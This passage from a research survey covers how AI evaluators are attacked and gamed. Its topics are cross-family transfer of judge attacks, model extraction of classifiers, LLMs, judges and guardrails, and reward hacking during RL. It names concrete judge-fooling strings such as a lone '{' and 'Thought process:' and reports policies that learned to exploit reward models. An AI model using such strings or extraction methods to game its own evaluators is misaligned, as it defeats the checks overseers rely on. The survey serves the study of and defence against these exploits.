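| Short strings, many with chat markers | Same family, Omni-Judge | 99% |
| Short strings from other models | Different families, Omni-Judge | 30% |
| Short strings from other models | Different families, Qwen3-30B | 98% |
| Injected text optimized on Llama 3 8B | Different families, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | 79% and 88% |

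The results for the preambles and for Omni-Judge fit this explanation, and so do the results for the four-word phrase, which earlier researchers had found by searching on a different judge. In the tests by Alazraki and colleagues, the phrase slightly raised the score from Command R+ but lowered the scores from the other three judges.

But those three judges also gave lower scores after the other three simple edits in that comparison, which lengthened the answer, invented a citation or claimed that most people liked it. Together with BITE's results, this suggests that judges share only some stylistic preferences. Clear headings may raise scores from most judges, but padding does not.

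The last row of the table, on JudgeDeceiver, is a problem for the other half of the explanation. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, this gradient-based attack on judges transferred well from a small Llama model to two commercial models of other families. By contrast, the survey reports that strings from GCG, which also uses gradients, failed to transfer in a study of judges that check for harmful content. JudgeDeceiver's text may have transferred better because other models could read it as an instruction, whereas a meaningless string depends on one model's peculiarities.

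The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that attacks using one family's chat markers work best within that family. Attacks that use ordinary words can work across families, as they did with Qwen3-30B and with the near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested on Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude models. However, Omni-Judge accepted almost none of the near-empty answers when Li, Wu and Liu tried them.

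The attacker's search method could matter as much as what the attacker changes. BITE starts again for each question and learns from 25 noisy scores. The preamble generator learned from tens of thousands of questions, so it had to find changes that worked on many of them, which may also make those changes more likely to work on other judges. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found a similar result for *prompt injection* against AI agents, rather than evaluators. It trained a small model to write injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, and without further training, that model also succeeded against all six other models tested.

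An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same questions, surrogate and query budget for two attacks. One would only rewrite answers in fluent prose, and the other would only add a string of up to seven tokens. Each attack would have two versions, one tuned for each question and one developed on a large set of questions and tested on new ones. The researchers would rescore the winning answers on the surrogate to remove lucky scores, then submit them to one judge from the surrogate's family and one from a different family.

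If style transfers widely and token effects do not, moving to another family should reduce the string attack's success much more than the rewriting attack's. If transfer depends on the search method instead, the versions developed on many questions should transfer better for both kinds of attack. Reliably detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between the two reductions would take roughly 200 questions per condition. The experiment would also need several pairs of judges, because a result from one pair could reflect a peculiarity of either judge.

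## Experiments on copying a model through its interface

An attacker who cannot find a public model close enough to the target can try to train a surrogate on the target's answers. How much the surrogate helps depends on what the attacker has managed to copy.

### Three aims

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three aims that are often all called "stealing" a model. The first is accuracy, where the copy does the task as well as the target does. The second is fidelity, where the copy gives the same verdict as the target on each input, even when that verdict is wrong. The third and most ambitious is to recover the target's parameters, or at least a network that behaves identically on every possible input.

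Someone copying a model to compete with it mostly wants the copy to be accurate, whether the target is a small classifier or a chatbot copied through a large distillation campaign. Accuracy is little help to someone who wants to game an evaluator, because they need a copy that makes the same errors as the evaluator. Suppose a filter judges 90% of messages correctly. A copy that is also right 90% of the time could make all its errors on other messages. The two would then agree on 80% of messages, and no error found on the copy would work on the filter. A copy that was always right would be useless for this purpose, because it would have no errors to find.

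To game an evaluator through a copy, an attacker needs the copy to agree with the evaluator (fidelity) on the unusual inputs that attacks produce, where agreement is hardest to get. Recovering the evaluator's parameters would give the attacker fidelity on every input, along with exact gradients.

### Copying simple models and text classifiers

For simple models, all three aims can be met at once. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that let customers train models and sell access to them. One common type, logistic regression, returns the probability

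p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where x is the input, w holds one weight per feature and β is a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough. If a model with a single feature returns 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1, then β = 0 and w ≈ 1.

On Amazon's service, this took 650 queries and 70 seconds for one model and 1,485 queries for another. Copying two decision trees on a second service, BigML, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using a different method that relied on confidence values to tell a tree's branches apart. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand queries, so the more expensive tree would have cost at most about $20 to copy. The targets were the researchers' own models, trained on public data, and each copy matched its target on every input tested.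 When the service returned only labels, copies of several types of model still matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but making them took up to 100 times as many queries.

Equation solving does not extend to large language models, so later attackers trained their copies on the target's answers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. They had none of the target's training data. They queried each classifier with sentences from Wikipedia or random words, then fine-tuned another copy of BERT on the answers. The table gives the results for the Wikipedia queries, with costs estimated from Google's prices.

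| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

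Hiding the scores had little effect on how often the copy agreed with the original. With labels alone, agreement fell from 94.9% to 94.2% on sentiment and rose slightly on the yes-or-no questions. The copy starts from a model that already handles language, so it only has to learn the task from the answers.

For tasks with two possible answers, the table also reveals how many errors the copy shares with the target. The share of inputs that both get wrong is

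(target's error rate + copy's error rate − disagreement) / 2.

For sentiment, both models were wrong on (6.9 + 8.6 − 5.1)/2 = 5.2% of the inputs. The copy was wrong on 8.6%, so about 60% of its errors were also errors of the target. An attacker who submitted the copy's mistakes to the target would have succeeded more often than not. On the yes-or-no questions, the target shared 45% of the $5 copy's errors and 66% of the $516 copy's. Some of this overlap comes from inputs that any model would find hard, and all of the inputs were ordinary text that nobody had tuned to fool a model.

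### Where copies stop agreeing

Agreement between a copy and the original model drops sharply on unusual inputs. Krishna and colleagues also copied a system that answers questions by picking words out of a passage, and they scored the overlap between the two models' answers from 0 to 100. The copy scored 86.6 on the task's real questions, but 59.2 on new nonsense questions made in the same way as its training questions.

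The researchers also trained five versions of the target on its original data, changing only the random seed. These versions agreed with one another at 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on nonsense built from Wikipedia. So a copy that cost about $115 in queries was roughly as close to the target as a model trained on the target's own data without any queries. The copy was slightly further away on real questions and slightly closer on nonsense.

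Jagielski and colleagues looked for the limit of this approach by giving the attacker nearly everything, including the exact training set and method. Their small networks sorted pictures of clothing into ten types. Differences in the random starting point and the order of the data were enough to make the networks disagree. They agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of random noise. Even with all the random seeds matched, agreement on the altered pictures reached only 73.6%, because graphics processors do not always perform the same sums in the same order.

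By contrast, making an accurate copy can take very few queries. On photographs of house numbers, 250 queries were enough for a copy with 95.8% accuracy, compared with the target's 97.4%. The attacker also had about 73,000 unlabelled photographs of the same kind, which accounted for much of the copy's accuracy.

The distinction between a copy's ability and its fidelity also matters for current language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction attacks and finds that their ranking depends on which one is measured. Larger query budgets did not always produce better copies.

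### Recovering parameters

Training leaves too much to chance for an exact match, so Jagielski and colleagues also tried to compute the weights directly. Their targets had a single hidden layer of units, each of which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Along a straight line through the space of inputs, such a network's output is a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever one unit switches on or off. The change of slope at the bend reveals that unit's weights, up to a scale factor that nobody could recover. (Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.)

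The method took about 12 queries per parameter, or 150,000 for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000. The copy of the larger network disagreed with its target on 2 of 10,000 test pictures. An improved version handled up to 400,000 parameters, and every altered picture that fooled one of its copies also fooled the original. This is the clearest evidence that a good enough copy gives the attacker white-box access in practice. But the method required outputs with 64-bit precision and a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the attacker can't easily tell which layer a bend belongs to, and small errors in one layer grow in the next.

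Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to recover one layer of a much larger model. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector h and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get one score, called a logit, for each token it could write next:

z = W h.

The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions. One family of open models, for example, has 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions. The scores therefore vary in far fewer independent ways than their number suggests.

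Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector, which the attacker cannot see | Scores, which the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The scores for C are twice the scores for A plus the scores for B. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because two numbers determine every hidden vector. The matrix of responses therefore has rank two however many rows the attacker adds, so the attacker can read the hidden width from the rank. In a real model, rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop between successive singular values, which measure the size of the matrix's independent components. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the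 drop appeared once the attacker had collected slightly more than 2,048 responses.

The responses also reveal W, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, the scores for A and B placed side by side equal W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors. No further query can determine this matrix, because changes to W and to the hidden vectors can cancel out, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' pair of networks.

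Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which brings them into the top five beside the token R that would have come first anyway. If y is the reported log-probability, then for each boosted token i

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

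Each query thus yields four logits relative to R, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final matrix of two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and confirmed their widths as 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld the widths at OpenAI's request. They did not extract the full final matrix of either version, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

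Every other layer stayed secret. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the next one and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other measures, refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which would raise the attack's cost about tenfold.

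The method is even less useful against most evaluators, because it only works if the model returns more numbers than its hidden width. A reward model returns a single score, so a matrix of its scores has rank one whatever the width, and a classifier with a score for each category of harm reveals little more. An LLM judge with an open interface could leak its last layer, but an attacker wants to know which texts score highly, and that depends mainly on the earlier layers.

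### Copies of judges and guardrails

For LLM judges, then, the realistic aim is a trained copy. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied four general-purpose models acting as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one dedicated reward model. Their main copies were open models with one to two billion parameters. They used budgets of a few hundred to about 2,000 queries.

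The researchers saved queries by asking the target only for scores. Scoring ten answers to the same question takes ten queries and yields a full ranking and 45 pairwise comparisons. These derived comparisons matched the judges' direct comparisons about 89% of the time. The researchers also favored questions that differed from those they had already asked, questions where the copy's score was uncertain, and questions where the copy's verdict changed when they padded the answers or swapped their order.

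The best copies reached 73.3% accuracy on scores, 87.0% on comparisons and 71.6% on rankings. With GPT-5.4 as the judge on one dataset, the copy's score was within one point of the judge's on a ten-point scale 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. It is hard to tell from these figures how closely the copies reproduce the judges, because the answers came from 25 models of varying quality, and two competent judges would agree on many pairs of these answers even if neither had copied the other.

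Content filters can be copied in the same way. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) built imitations of the safeguards in three commercial chatbots for less than $85 in fees. They report that the imitations matched more than 92% of the originals' rules, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about values. When they tried known jailbreak prompts, the imitations gave more toxic replies than the originals on every measure. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inferred a stand-in for a safety reward from the answers of a model trained to be safe, without querying any reward model.

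There is little evidence that copying a judge or a reward model makes it easier to game. Yao and colleagues say that a copied guardrail would help with later attacks, but their experiments test only the copy, not attacks built on it. Better evidence comes from older systems. Papernot and colleagues used a trained substitute to attack a remote image classifier, and Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks built on their nearly exact copies of small networks all transferred to the originals. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) copies BERT classifiers for sentiment and topic, then uses the copies to attack the originals. *Order-Disorder* (2022) does the same to models that rank search results, learning only from the order of the results. This approach has also been used against a deployed system, Proofpoint's email filter.

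A high success rate in such a test wouldn't show that copying the judge is worthwhile, since attacks built on public models transfer too. The copy should be compared with a public model, which takes no queries to the judge to obtain. Suppose that copying a judge takes 2,000 queries, that one in four attacks built on the copy works on the target, and that one in ten built on a public model does. The attacker then needs an average of four submissions per success instead of ten, so the six saved each time add up to the 2,000 queries after about 333 successes. A spammer might reach that number, but someone submitting a single paper would not. If only failed submissions risk a ban, however, avoiding six of them per success could be worth far more to the attacker than the 2,000 queries.

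The transfer rate may also be lower than expected from the agreement figures. A search that maximizes the copy's score tends to find inputs that the copy overrates, and the copy's scores for many of those will differ from the target's.

### What efficient copying relies on

Attackers with small budgets try to get more from each query by using earlier answers to choose the next question. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tests a defence that exploits this strategy against attackers copying GPT-4.1's knowledge of medicine, finance and law. The strongest attacker picked out names and concepts from the model's last answer, then asked about the ones its copy was weakest on.

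The trap is a set of 1,500 linked topics per field that are true but useless, such as obsolete medical theories. When a session contains many long questions asking for definitions, which suggests an extraction attempt, the system adds a passing mention of one of these topics to its answers. The attacker's copy has no information about the topic, so the attacker asks about it, and the reply mentions three more.

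The table shows how often the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on medical exam questions after 500 queries.

| How the attacker chose queries | No defence | With the trap |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| The most uncertain item in a fixed pool | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| From concepts in the last answer | 62.3% | 54.1% |

Without the defence, an attacker who based new questions on earlier answers did 15 percentage points better than one who asked random questions. In a related test, about three-quarters of the first attacker's queries went into the trap, but the resulting copy was still better than one built from random questions with no defence in place.

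Dai and Dong argue that the trap works to the extent that an attacker relies on the content of the answers. In a wider comparison, an attacker who followed up on answers lost 7.8 points, while one who sent ordinary-looking exam questions lost 0.9, which is within the margin of error. The pattern is not entirely consistent, since two attackers with fixed pools, described in much the same way, lost 4.4 and 8.3 points. Dividing the 500 queries among 20 sessions also reduced the loss to about one point, because the system's measure of suspicion builds up separately in each session.

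An evaluator that returns only a label or a score gives the attacker no concepts to follow up, so the operator cannot plant false leads. The attack by Sun and colleagues chooses queries from a prepared pool according to the copy's uncertainty, so it resembles the second row of the table more than the third. This kind of trap might still slow an attacker copying a judge that explains its verdicts, if the attacker uses those explanations to decide what to ask next.

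## Training runs in which the policy sees only rewards

A policy in training can learn to game its evaluator without a copy of it, because the evaluator itself scores every output. Training runs show which of the evaluator's errors the policy learns to exploit, and how soon.

### How rewards become a search

The simplest version is a policy that chooses among a fixed list of answer types and has one adjustable number for each. After every batch, training raises a type's number if its rewards were above average and lowers it if they were below. Suppose a faulty evaluator accepts one rare type with probability a and accepts the policy's answers overall with probability q. While the rare type's share p is small, it grows at a rate of roughly

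c p² (a − q),

where c depends mainly on the learning rate. The rate contains p twice because the policy earns nothing from a type it doesn't sample, and because the same change in a number moves a rare type's share less than a common one's. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then sudden. The wait is proportional to 1/[p(a − q)], so a type that is ten times rarer takes ten times longer to spread. If a is below q, the type dies out even though the evaluator often accepts it.

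Ray trained policies that saw only rewards against the deliberately faulty checkers described earlier. The average reward reached 0.97 in arithmetic and 1.00 in a task that required structured software commands, but stricter checkers marked only 17% and 18% of the answers correct, respectively. When the stricter checkers supplied the reward instead, the policies got about 91% right. This shows that a policy can find a checker's errors from rewards alone. It doesn't show how long a language model would take, because the policy could choose only from prepared templates, many of which were exploits.

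### Curves of rising and falling quality

The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured how true quality changes as a policy gets higher scores from a reward model. Having people rate the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

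The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold score R, measured from its starting value:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. In the best-of-n formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and in the reinforcement learning formula the factor is e², or about 7.4. If best-of-n peaked at 33 answers, for example, choosing the best of 60,000 by the proxy's score would be no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

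The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. It peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Adding a penalty for divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on their training settings.

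They did not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. It therefore rises very slowly with more data, by about 40% when going from a thousand comparisons to a million. Allowing more divergence than about log(pM) brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6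 to 4 billion parameters, the square-root rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's outputs, but not reinforcement learning.

Both studies treat the gold model's scores as truth, including its mistakes. The curves also average over many kinds of answer, so an operator could use them to decide when to stop training but not to predict which error the policy is about to exploit.

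### The same reward models under gradients and under training

Access to an evaluator's weights should make it easier to game. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried with and without that access to game process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They tested two sizes of Skywork and one Qwen model.

The white-box attack used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when inserted into them. The tokens were developed on eight solutions to 2024 AIME problems and tested on eight solutions to 2025 problems. The black-box attack involved training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as its only reward.

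| Process reward model | Score of flawed 2025 solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens | Reward reached by the trained policy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 → 0.92 | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.32 → 0.38 | No training run | No training run |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

The optimized tokens failed completely against the Qwen model, but a policy with access only to the model's scores got the maximum reward in under 100 training steps. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The model scores a solution by its worst step, so an answer with no mistakes does well, and this one has none because it contains no mathematics.

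The same rule explains why the tokens failed. The gradient attack could add text to a flawed solution but could not remove the flawed step, which kept the score low. The policy could leave out the solution altogether. A test that allows only added tokens can therefore miss an exploit that relies on deletion, even if the attacker has the weights. The gradient search was also not very effective. It lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.66 to 0.44 on the solutions it was developed on, which suggests a poor search as much as a robust model.

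The policy trained against the small Skywork model wrote long, elaborate, wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword these solutions without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the reward came from style. Training raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't have come from correct solutions, because accuracy stayed near zero.

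These experiments are small, with sixteen solutions for the token attack and one training run for each of two reward models. The problems were far too hard for the policy, so it had almost no way to earn more reward without gaming the reward model.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Testing a judge on fixed examples can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied checkers for mathematics. Rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones, usually because of an unexpected format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers the rules rejected, which raised the trained policy's average on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

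Fine-tuning the small model to be a better judge made it more accurate on fixed examples, but the policy trained with it learned to produce text that fooled it, and the policy's benchmark average peaked at 55.6. The policy trained with the original, less accurate judge did not have this problem.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. It combines the judge's error rates with the policy's propensities. With N outputs per training step, they define a pattern's exposure as

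N × propensity × false-positive rate,

which is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training. They predicted that the policy would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

In a run with 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time earns an average of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns 2.3. The policy gets more reward from the first pattern, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second.

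### Seeding the exploits

To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed to control how often a policy produced each pattern. They used 14 patterns that earlier researchers had found to fool judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters, and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 mathematics problems.

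The researchers then fine-tuned a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. A pattern's share therefore did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, and three used a policy with no seeded patterns. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues tested the policy on 100 problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

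The policy exploited some pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, the highest propensity in 2, and neither in 5.

False-positive rates still helped identify which patterns were at risk of being exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared exploited patterns with unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the four main judges. The exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97% of the comparisons and the higher false-positive rate in 94%. An operator who knows only the judge's error rates can make a good list of dangerous patterns, but needs the policy's propensities to predict which will be exploited first.

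The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests, and the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs partly address both problems. Each started from its own policy, seeded with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair of patterns.

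| Judge | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewards per step | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
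| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six runs. False-positive rates alone would have predicted the wrong exploit in four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the other two.

The result also explains why, with the same starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the model it was made from in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Fine-tuning had made the judge better on ordinary answers but worse on a few strange ones. Newer judges can have the same weakness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

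### Timing, and what happens after the first exploit

The first exploit appeared at a step roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, which is consistent with the simple model of a growing answer type. Lyu and colleagues also tried a formula based on steady exponential growth, which matched the order of events less closely.

Exposure at the start of training doesn't predict which pattern lasts. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern overtook the initial winner 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end. Each time, the replacement had the higher false-positive rate. Once most outputs are exploits that the judge accepts 61% of the time, those exploits earn only average rewards, but a pattern accepted 90% of the time still earns above-average rewards and can take over if the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table, the policy had stopped producing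 the alternative by then, so the original exploit stayed.

A patch may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. In two repeated runs with the previously winning pattern blocked, the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than the first time. Across four runs with one pattern blocked, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

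### Why hard problems matter

In these experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Even for patterns with high exposure, it never occurred on easy problems, which the original policy solved five to seven times.

The reason lies in the group-based advantage, which DeepSeek-R1's training also used. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted output has an advantage of

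√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, judges accepted about 21% of outputs on the hard problems and about 64% on the easy ones, which gives accepted outputs advantages of 1.8 and 0.7 respectively. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore moves the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

Counting both accepted and rejected attempts, the average reinforcement per attempt for a pattern with false-positive rate a is proportional to (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the policy's mean pass rate.

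| Pattern's false-positive rate | Average gain, hard problems | Average gain, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 1.69 | 0.54 |

On easy problems, a pattern that fools the judge 61% of the time gets slightly less reward than the policy's ordinary answers, so training discourages it. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the contrast between them.

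### Why the unseeded policy found nothing

No exploitation occurred in the three main runs without seeded patterns. The original policy produced one of the 14 patterns in 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs. Even if a judge accepted every one, the total exposure would be about 0.03 rewards per step, while no pattern in the main runs was exploited with an exposure below 1.92. Under the timing rule, exploitation would start at around step 11,000, but nobody has checked whether the rule holds that far outside the tested range. Step 11,000 is far beyond the 300 steps of these runs but close to the 10,400 steps for which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained.

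Other policies find exploits without seeding. Huang and colleagues added no exploits to their training data, and neither did Zhao and colleagues, whose policy learned to answer with little but "Thought process:". Both used larger policies than Lyu and colleagues did. The experiments with seeded patterns explain which exploit a policy learns when it can find several, but they don't show how many a large policy can find.

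They also cover only one policy, one training method, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns known in advance. A more capable policy might find exploits that nobody has identified beforehand, and then there would be no false-positive rate to measure.

### Checking before training begins

Fuzzing, which means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to find its bugs, can measure the part of exposure that depends on the judge. Ray generated wrong answers of known types and gave each to a faulty checker and a stricter one. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong software commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none.

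Adding the checks one at a time showed which ones reduced false positives most. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and reading numbers more strictly removed the rest. For programs, ignoring printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero. Ray planted the bugs, so these figures do not describe typical checkers. The zero rates apply only to the types of error tested.

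How often a policy hacks before training does not reliably predict how soon hacking will become common during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Policies that hacked more before training sometimes reached onset later than those that hacked less. Onset also varied with the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each, the learning rate and chance. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings gave an average error of 24%.

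This does not contradict the results on exposure, which compare patterns within one run under the same settings. But it does mean that a low starting rate doesn't guarantee a safe run. Even in the two-pattern runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation came at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores, for each problem, the chance that the policy answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. It learns from recorded runs how each batch of results shifts those chances. After learning from ten runs of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the median onset of hacking for a policy of 4 billion with an average error of 11%. Hacking started sooner when the policy made more attempts per problem, and when it trained on easy problems before hard ones. With an order chosen using the simulator, training continued almost twice as long before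 hacking took over. The method needs a detector for the hacks and example runs that contain them, so it can't warn of an unknown exploit.

### Rewards based on rubrics

Medical advice and scientific explanations often have no single answer to check, so developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or the criteria are incomplete.

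In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. For each checkpoint, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

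| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more often, because the remaining genuine improvements become harder to find. But results on HealthBench, an outside set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, suggest real damage. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

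The judges made mundane mistakes, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. During training, the policy led the judges to make more of these mistakes, but the proportions hardly changed, and there was no sign of a single exploit like a lone "{".

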